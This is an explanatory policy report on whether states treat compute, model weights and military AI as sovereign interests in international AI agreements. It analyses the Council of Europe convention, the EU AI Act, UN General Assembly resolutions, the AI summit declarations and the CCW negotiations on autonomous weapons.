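# Whether states treat compute, model weights and military AI as sovereign interests in international AI agreements

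## Three assets and the ways an agreement can treat them

Governments use international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) to set out common rules, promises or principles for the technology. Only some of these agreements bind their parties under international law. The governments that negotiate them are reluctant to place their compute, model weights and military AI under outside control.

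Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Model weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model does its task well, for example predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file to themselves (closed-weight models), while others let anyone download it (open-weight models). Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence to weapons that select and attack targets.

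### Chips, files and uses

Compute is the easiest of the three to find, count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of chips as a policy tool, gives four reasons: outsiders can detect large installations, owners can shut users out, anyone with the specifications can measure the quantity, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. Physical scale explains much of this. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields. A chip is also a rivalrous good, so while one user occupies its capacity, nobody else can use it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

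*Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, is an example of counting compute from outside a data centre. It estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, a model that infers power from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of the likely chips. The estimate is 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

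Such counts can miss much. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an outsider who finds the building still does not know which models run there. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that AI chips may sit in sensitive military facilities, and that better algorithms may reduce the compute a dangerous system needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reached a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 by two separate methods, but claimed confidence only within an order of magnitude. Outsiders therefore cannot count compute well at present, though an inspector with access could.

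Weights are much harder to control. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes a Singaporean model with 7 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smaller model is a 14-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick, and GPT-4 would be 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one desktop hard drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and a developer cannot recall a file after publishing it. Contracts, intellectual property law and criminal law limit copying to a degree, but less reliably across borders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

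Even with the weights, an operator needs thousands of chips in a data centre to serve a large model to many users. A thief or a foreign government with the weights of a frontier model and little compute could study and adapt the model but could not run it for a whole economy. Control over chips therefore gives some indirect control over what people do with weights, though less for small models than for large ones.

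Military AI differs from compute and model weights because it is defined by its use. Nothing in a chip or a weights file marks it as military. Deciding whether a system counts as military AI requires knowing who operates it and for what purpose, and armed forces are reluctant to tell outsiders either. The category ranges from software that schedules truck repairs to software that picks targets, so a state that refuses to discuss "military AI" may be protecting anything in that range.

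### Sovereign interest and its neighbours

In this report, a sovereign interest is a matter that a state claims the sole right to decide, so that an agreement either omits it or leaves it to the state's own judgement.

"Strategic asset" is the older of them. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, complain that policymakers have used "strategic" for decades without settling what it means, and propose a formula:

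Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the cost or benefit that firms and individual military services ignore when they act on their own, so that the state has to step in. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit stays within one nation rather than spreading to its rivals. The three terms are multiplied together, so an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. Machine guns matter in war, but they do not qualify because armies can readily buy them. Even nuclear weapons may score low, since states already give them all the attention they need. Integrated circuits have qualified since 1980 because they have few substitutes and an adversary could cut off the supply.

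The formula helps a government decide where to focus its attention, but it does not determine whether that government will accept a foreign limit on the asset. A state could bargain over a highly strategic asset if it got enough in return, and it could refuse to discuss nuclear weapons at all, whatever their score.

Chavez defines "sovereign AI" as a national government's policy of placing the development, deployment and control of AI in domestic hands, and observes that governments are often unclear about what this sovereignty consists of. Later definitions make sovereignty a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers", and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reduces the idea to operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act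 on those decisions within local limits.

A government can pursue sovereign AI while giving up exclusive control. Most of the national models that Chavez lists are open-weight. The sponsoring government pays for a model in the national language and then lets anyone download it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that mid-sized states would protect their sovereignty best by pooling their compute under joint governance. The word "sovereign" in a programme's name is therefore weak evidence that the state would refuse an international commitment on the same asset.

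### Six treatments

The provisions of agreements are better evidence. The table sorts them into six treatments. This scheme was created for this reference and has no legal standing, and the clauses in the table are invented.

| Treatment | Effect on the asset | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The text covers neighbouring matters and never mentions the asset | "Each Party shall publish a list of the AI systems that its public hospitals use." |
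| Exclusion | The asset lies outside the agreement altogether | "This Agreement does not apply to AI systems that a Party's armed forces develop or use." |
| Security exception | A duty exists, but a party may set it aside for its security | "A Party may suspend its duties on the supply of AI chips where it considers this necessary for its security." |
| Affirmed national right | The parties record that each state decides for itself | "Each Party has the right to decide who may receive model weights from its territory." |
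| Sharing | Other parties gain access to the asset or its benefits | "Each Party shall offer researchers from other Parties a tenth of the computing time in its public data centres." |
| Control | The parties owe each other a limit | "No Party shall permit a training run above 10²⁷ operations without the consent of all Parties." |

Only exclusions, security exceptions and affirmed rights express a sovereign interest, and they differ in force. Under an exclusion, the agreement's duties never apply to the asset. Under a security exception, the duties apply but a state can suspend them, and other parties can dispute its grounds for doing so unless the clause is self-judging. The invented clause is self-judging because the words "where it considers" let the party that wants to suspend its duties decide whether it may. An affirmed right can be the strongest of the three politically, since every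 signatory has endorsed the claim, although it may change nothing in law.

Silence is the hardest treatment to interpret. Negotiators may have left chips out because a powerful state insisted on it, or because the agreement was about hospitals and nobody thought of chips. Readers can distinguish these cases only from the negotiating record, which is often secret.

Sharing and control both reduce a state's sole discretion over an asset, but a state that shares its compute still owns it and may be able to withdraw it. The table uses "control" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean a limit that a state owes to other states. Export licences for chips do not meet this definition, because a government requires them under its own law and can change that law without asking anyone. Whether a limit is legally binding is a separate question, since a non-binding declaration can also contain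 a limit, though only as a promise.

### One model under three headings

Suppose a company sells access over the internet to a model it has trained to process text and images. Customers abroad send documents and photographs to the company's data centre and get answers back, while the weights stay in the data centre. An agreement on trade or consumer product safety could cover this service, and governments would have little reason to call it a sovereign interest.

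The company then licenses the weights to a telephone operator in a second country. The file now crosses a border, and the exporting government may want a say in that. After delivery, the company relies on a contract instead of its own security to control the weights. It can forbid certain uses, though it may not be able to detect a breach. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military applications, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

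In the third stage, the second country's defence ministry obtains the file from the operator and trains the model further on drone footage to rank vehicles as possible targets. This takes far less compute than the original training run, and the model already had most of its capabilities as a commercial product. But if both countries belong to an agreement that excludes military AI, the agreement does not cover the ministry's version, though it still covers the telephone operator's copy.

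The file has changed little between the second stage and the third, and the hardware may not have changed at all, so an exclusion for military AI covers more than it appears to. If the ministry runs its version in a data centre that also serves civilian customers, it can object to inspection of the whole building, which makes it hard to check a limit on compute that nobody meant to exempt. A state could even place chips in military facilities to avoid inspection. How often states would do so is unknown, but negotiators who write separate rules for the three assets will find that the assets overlap in practice.

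### Who has the compute

Any clause on compute would apply to parties that hold very unequal amounts of it. In a November 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of world AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The US and Chinese shares match those in Epoch AI's count of the performance of known chip clusters as of May 2025. Newer counts measure somewhat different things.

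| Count | What it measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Performance of known clusters | about 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute delivered since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* | Current share, by power draw | not given | about 11% | roughly 5% |
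| Same forecast | Current share, by chip performance | not given | about 5% | not given |

The October 2026 count is the better guide because the cluster data cover only part of the world's chips. The memo's chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, whereas Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million. In the last two rows, which come from a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, China's share doubles when compute is measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. A treaty that capped each party's compute would have to choose a unit, and the choice would matter to both China and the United States.

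All these figures count chips by the country they are in, which does not show who controls them. The memo describes the United States as "controlling" three-quarters of compute, but Epoch AI counted the compute located there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that location does not determine who uses a machine, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese firms get about a fifth of their compute this way, from data centres abroad. Most of the owners are companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to another Epoch AI count. The compute that Washington treats as a national asset is mostly private property, and any treaty limit it accepted would need domestic law to bind those five firms.

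Most states have little or nothing to put under control. A University of Oxford analysis, reported by the Croatian trade publication Mreža in *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found that only 33 countries have data centres fit for AI and 24 have compute suited to training advanced models. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the terms "Compute North" for countries that can develop AI at home, "Compute South" for those equipped mainly to run it, and "Compute Desert" for the rest. For states outside the first group, Abecassis and colleagues see a choice between dependency on US or Chinese systems and weakness without them. One would expect these states to ask for sharing, and the two with the most compute to prefer silence or an affirmed right. A cap on compute would not constrain most countries today, so many votes for one would mean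 less than the votes of two or three governments.

### Two questions for the evidence

One descriptive question is which of the six treatments states give to compute, model weights and military AI. The answer may differ by asset and by forum, since a government can exclude military AI from one agreement and negotiate about it in another.

The other is causal, and harder. If states guard an asset and no binding international control on it exists, the classification may have made control less likely, for instance because ministries and companies have built their plans around the asset's protected status and would resist any change. Or rivalry may have produced both, since states that fear each other will guard their chips and also refuse to limit them, and the legal label has no effect of its own. If the label itself matters, even friendly states should find it hard to accept limits on an asset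 once they have classified it this way, and the difficulty should persist after relations between rivals improve. If rivalry is the cause, states should treat the same asset differently with allies than with adversaries, and the treatment should change when relations do.

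## What civilian AI agreements say

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must ensure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from an AI system's design to its retirement. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China, India and Russia did not.

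### Article 3 of the convention

Article 3 sets the treaty's scope and deals separately with national security, research and defence. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is a security exception in the six-way scheme. The clause adds an "understanding" that such activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions.

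The clause has no phrase such as "where it considers", so its wording does not make it self-judging. Another party could argue that an activity is unrelated to national security and raise the matter in the Conference of the Parties, which will follow up on the treaty. But according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the treaty's slow start, the Conference will be neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. In practice, each government will probably decide for itself whether the clause applies.

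The Explanatory Report of the Council of Europe (2024), a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation, describes the exception as narrow. It applies "only if and insofar as" an activity relates to national security, regardless of who carries the activity out. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes. If a ministry uses one translation model for asylum files and for intercepted messages, the treaty covers its use on the asylum files. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on an international law blog, nevertheless calls the clause a "blanket exemption". The European Commission (2025) also described national security activities as "excluded from the scope" when it proposed that the EU ratify the treaty.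 If parties read the clause that way, it will work much like a full exclusion.

The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This clause affects compute and weights more directly than the security clause does, because a developer trains a model before releasing it. A training run and the weights it produces would normally fall outside the convention until the model is released. According to the Explanatory Report, a released system should in principle comply with the convention, including in how its developer designed it. It is unclear how the clause applies to a model that a company uses every day in its own work but never sells.

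Governments wanted this exclusion because they feared that prescriptive rules on research would stifle innovation, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the negotiations based on interviews with participants. That reason is economic, so an exclusion is not always a claim of sovereignty.

The defence clause is the shortest and the most complete: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It sets no conditions and does not mention human rights, although the Explanatory Report adds that other international law still covers military AI. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute of 1949, which excludes defence from the organisation's work, so they would have needed a different forum to regulate military AI. The clause is therefore weak evidence of how these states regard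 military AI in particular, since they would also have had to exclude military ships or military medicine.

The convention contains no rule on chips, data centres or weights, and its scope explains why. The Explanatory Report states that the drafters did not intend to regulate AI technologies "as such" or to expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI. The treaty covers what governments do to people with AI, so a clause on who owns the chips has no obvious place in it.

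Private companies own most of the world's compute and the weights of most leading models, so the treaty's rule on private actors matters too. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. In the three declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway says it will apply the principles to companies, the EU says it will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chooses other measures. According to Hoxtell, US negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies' use of AI and for companies acting on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them.

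### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention was still not in force in late October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU completed that ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including those three. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

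Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Ratification requires parliamentary votes and legal checks that a signature does not. It would also start the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the treaty, monitor how governments carry it out and over time build shared expectations. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning law that is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. However, the law of treaties already requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose.

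Military AI can't easily explain the reluctance, since Article 3 already excludes it. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration, and some of the other governments may simply be slow.

### The EU AI Act and the origin of the security exception

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without ratification. Although it is the EU's domestic law to outsiders such as the United States, member states such as Germany share it with one another, which makes it the strongest example of states accepting common rules on AI.

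Article 2(3) excludes from the Act any system marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a company. It also leaves member states' competences in national security unchanged. The exclusion is wider than the convention's defence clause because it applies to the intelligence services as well as the armed forces. The word "exclusively" limits it. A recital explains that a military system comes under the Act if its owner uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily. An army's image-recognition model would therefore come under the Act when the army lends it to the police to find missing persons.

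The exclusion grew during the negotiations. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only "military purposes". Member states then argued that the exclusion had to cover all security, intelligence and defence applications, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". That provision predates any AI policy and is the clearest example of an affirmed national right.

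The same states were much less protective of compute and weights. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers that publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. These rules are not control in the scheme's strict sense, because they do not cap compute and the duties are owed by companies to the Union, not by states to one another. They do show that governments can include compute in shared law and give a common authority powers over it. The member states may have found this easy because the EU holds so little of the world's compute and most of the companies whose models exceed the threshold are American or Chinese.

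The AI Act's security exclusion then carried over into the convention. The Commission was negotiating the treaty for the member states while they were still arguing about the Act, and it delayed the talks until it had instructions. Once the states agreed on the wider exclusion, the Council of the EU gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty. US officials had argued for including it. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, they reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join, and that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds. The US officials gave way when the Europeans could not change their position.

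This episode is what one would expect if legal classifications have force of their own. The two sides were allies, so rivalry does not explain the result. A legal category that the member states had fixed at home limited what their negotiator could agree to abroad. But the category was national security in general, which the member states had guarded for decades, and they might have refused even without the AI Act. The account also relies on what unnamed officials later told a researcher about their own motives, and the Biden administration has since been replaced by one with different views.

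### The United Nations resolutions

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but nearly every government takes part in them. The United States led the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, excludes military AI through a definition in its preamble, which limits the resolution to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". A reader who misses that definition could think the resolution covers armed forces.

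The resolution favours sharing compute. It calls on states to help developing countries "harness data and compute resources" and to mobilise technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that recurs throughout the text. A state or company with chips can therefore support the resolution and still decline every request. The resolution does not mention model weights by name. The nearest passage encourages research into the benefits and risks of "open-source artificial intelligence systems" for development, but stops short of endorsing them. The Assembly also encourages states to act in line with their "national priorities and circumstances" and their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". This comes close to affirming a national right, although it covers AI policy as a whole rather than any particular asset.

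One paragraph sets a limit on AI use, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law. The commitment is weak because the text is non-binding, and the definition in the preamble excludes military systems. Still, it shows that the drafters could agree on a limit where they expected it to restrict states little.

China led the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), resolution 78/311, which passed without a vote on 1 July 2024 and also covers only the non-military domain. Over 140 countries sponsored it, and China's ambassador thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The resolution is about helping developing countries, but it also calls for "an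 open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase highlighted by the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. The ambassador used the occasion to attack a proposed US rule against investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The phrase about business is probably the closest China could get a UN text to criticising American restrictions without losing American support.

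The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, also limits its commitments to the non-military domain. It asks states to widen access to open AI models, training data and compute. It promises a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, but the UN General Assembly had to settle their terms of reference the following year.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter over successive drafts from that negotiation. A June 2025 draft before the UN General Assembly referred to the military only by implication, with a reminder that the Compact's actions were "to be undertaken in the non-military domain". The 24 June draft would have had the General Assembly note that the resolution "focuses on" that domain and "does not touch" military development or use. By 17 July, the draft before the General Assembly also limited all activities of the panel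 and the dialogue to "the non-military domain". Under a resolution that merely focuses on civilian AI, a scientific panel could still study a military system whose risks spill over into civilian life, but a limit on the panel's own activities makes that much harder.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a digital diplomacy project, the panel has 40 members and produces one yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore describe the risks of very large training runs but may not tell states to limit them. UN members launched the dialogue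 on 25 September 2025, and its topics include open models and gaps in AI capacity, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025). The resolution placed the first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and provided for a summary by the co-chairs. Such a summary records what delegations said, and delegations do not have to agree to its wording, so the Geneva session was never meant to produce a classification of compute, weights or anything else.

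A UN forum may exclude military AI because another forum handles it. The General Assembly's First Committee deals with military questions, and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), dates the Assembly's first resolution on military AI to December 2024. When the Assembly excluded the subject from its two resolutions of March and July 2024, it had already passed a resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, but none on military AI as a whole.

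### Summits and Chinese proposals

The AI summits that began in Britain have produced declarations with even less legal weight. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China endorsed, concerns the risks of "highly capable general-purpose AI models". It contains nothing on compute, weights or military use, and it leaves each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

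At Seoul in May 2024, governments again set no rule for compute, model weights or military AI. In a parallel document, 16 companies promised to invest in security that protects "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Governments accepted this promise but took on no corresponding duty themselves.

The Paris statement of February 2025 shifted the focus from safety to access. It supports building capacity in compute and model development and includes openness among its general aims. It lists humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, among subjects for further thought but sets no rule based on it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the text did too little on global governance and the harder questions of national security. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 kept the focus on access, with a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources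 more widely.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for more computing infrastructure, common standards for computing power and help for developing countries to obtain it. It also favours open-source communities across borders. The plan lists respect for national sovereignty as a guiding principle, but it offers to share computing power and model weights, which other governments might want to protect. The offer suits China because its companies publish many of their model weights and its access to foreign chips is restricted. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He presented it as a body for development and cooperation, not one that would limit what its members build.

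| Text | Legal force | Compute | Weights | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on parties once in force | Silence | Silence, but the research exclusion covers unreleased systems | Exclusion for defence, security exception for national security |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding | Reporting and safety duties above a threshold | Lighter duties for many open-weight models | Exclusion, with national security |
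| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Non-binding | Sharing on agreed terms | Silence, with guarded interest in open-source systems | Exclusion |
| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Non-binding | Sharing through capacity building | No rule | Exclusion |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Non-binding | Sharing | Sharing of open models | Exclusion |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Non-binding | No rule | Open models as a topic for discussion | Exclusion |
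| Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024 | Non-binding | No rule | No rule for states | Silence |
| Paris and New Delhi, 2025–2026 | Non-binding | Sharing through voluntary programmes | Openness as a general aim | No rule |
| China's Action Plan, 2025 | National proposal | Sharing | Support for open source | No rule |

Military AI is the only subject in the table that any text excludes outright. Governments protect chips and weights less explicitly, by making every transfer voluntary and setting no limits. They never declare that these assets are for each state alone to decide on. The AI Act is the only text in the table with enforceable duties tied to compute.

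### The bargain behind the exclusions

Supporters of the exclusions argue that states would not have agreed to anything without them. According to Hoxtell, many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, put wide participation in the convention ahead of an ambitious text. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, said the rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that governments could fit them to their own legal systems. The claim is well supported for the EU on national security, because its negotiator had no authority to sign a text without that exclusion, and for the United States on companies.

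Civil society groups objected that the exemptions conceded too much. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, warned that governments could use national security as cover for systems that violate rights. Surveillance and targeting are among the uses of AI that can harm people most, and it is strange that a treaty on AI and human rights need not cover intelligence services. Other critics saw the main danger in the private sector, where the convention lets each government choose its own measures. Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions probably made the treaty easier to join and less effective.

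Concessions on security and on companies persuaded the United States, the United Kingdom and others to sign the treaty, but two years later none of them had ratified it, which weakens the case for making those concessions. A stricter treaty might have had fewer signatures and no more ratifications. Leaving security out of a text can also lose the support of a government that wants it included, as the British objection at Paris suggests. The omission is easier to defend in the UN resolutions, because nearly 200 states would have been unlikely to reach consensus on a text about development if they had first had to settle the status of autonomous weapons.

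### Reading a silence

An agreement's subject helps somewhat in judging whether states left chips out deliberately to protect their interests. Nobody would expect chips in a human rights treaty, so their omission from the Council of Europe's convention is nearly worthless as evidence. Their omission from the Bletchley Declaration is more suggestive, because the declaration dealt with frontier models, which depend on enormous amounts of compute, and the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only two weeks earlier. American and Chinese officials had good reason to keep chips out of a declaration they both wanted to endorse. But they may equally have thought a short statement on safety was the wrong place to address export controls, and the published text fits either explanation.

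The phrase "non-military domain" appears in the American resolution, the Chinese one, the Global Digital Compact and the drafts of 2025. These explicit exclusions are not four independent decisions about military AI, because diplomats tend to reuse language that has already won consensus. The successive drafts for the panel are better evidence because negotiators made the wording stricter, which they would not have needed to do if they were only copying. The drafts do not record which governments asked for the change.

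## What texts and votes on military AI show

Governments discuss military AI, which their civilian texts leave out, mainly in two UN forums that take decisions in very different ways.

### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention's 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, which also works by consensus.

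The same rule applies to procedural decisions. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that, at the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others restricted the role of observers, so delegations met informally. A state can therefore slow the talks without stating any view on autonomous weapons.

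Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and a majority can pass a non-binding resolution against the wishes of the most powerful states. Members vote on disarmament drafts first in the First Committee, where all of them have a seat, and again in the full Assembly. The two totals often differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, for example, support for a resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 161 states in the committee to 166 in the Assembly, with Botswana and Grenada among the five additional states, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* noted.

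Governments that want binding limits on autonomous weapons have a majority in the UN General Assembly. They could add those limits to an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but only if every state in the Geneva talks consents. About a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW.

### From "possible measures" to an instrument

The mandates of the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) show that the parties have moved towards a text in small steps. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, dozens of countries wanted a ban. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) that Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one. The parties settled on telling the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022).

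In 2023 the parties replaced the "possible measures" with "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called this wording "a carefully crafted formula". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so opponents of a treaty could work on the elements without conceding that a treaty would follow.

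By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those steps. This covers only a small part of military AI. Software that ranks vehicles in drone footage as possible targets for an officer to choose among probably falls outside the description, even if the officer has a few seconds to decide and nearly always accepts the top suggestion.

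The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, describes the last session in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The group's report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions that most states supported. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. It also limits the relevant law to international humanitarian law, while earlier versions referred to international law in general, which includes human rights law.

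The deletion of "design and development" matters for model weights and compute because a rule on the design of weapons could have covered the company that trains a targeting model, and perhaps the testing of the weights before delivery. A rule on use applies only once armed forces have the weapon. If the eventual instrument covers only use, it will limit military AI at the stage that outsiders can least observe, and it will not cover model weights or compute.

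Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, which would have been enough in the UN General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus.

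### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. All except Panama had also sponsored the UN General Assembly draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). According to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

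Early on Saturday, 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", probably because the Turkish newspaper took its report from a French-language broadcaster. The new mandate gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

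Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit the text. The parties agreed for the first time to write an instrument, rather than just elements that might go into one, and they set a date. However, they postponed the dispute over legal form to 2028, when the consensus rule will still apply, so any party that dislikes a protocol can hold out for a declaration.

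Any of the three opponents could have blocked the new mandate under the consensus rule, but none did. They refused to promise a binding limit but accepted two years of work on a text about how armed forces may use a class of weapons. In terms of the six treatments, they are resisting control of military AI without insisting on its exclusion. They may only have wanted delay, since a mandate without a fixed legal form requires little of a reluctant state beyond its diplomats' time.

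### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on two series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons, which supports the work in Geneva, and one on AI in the military domain as a whole. Each entry in the table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | Year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
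| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | 163 in favour | – |
| AI in the military domain | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| AI in the military domain | 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |

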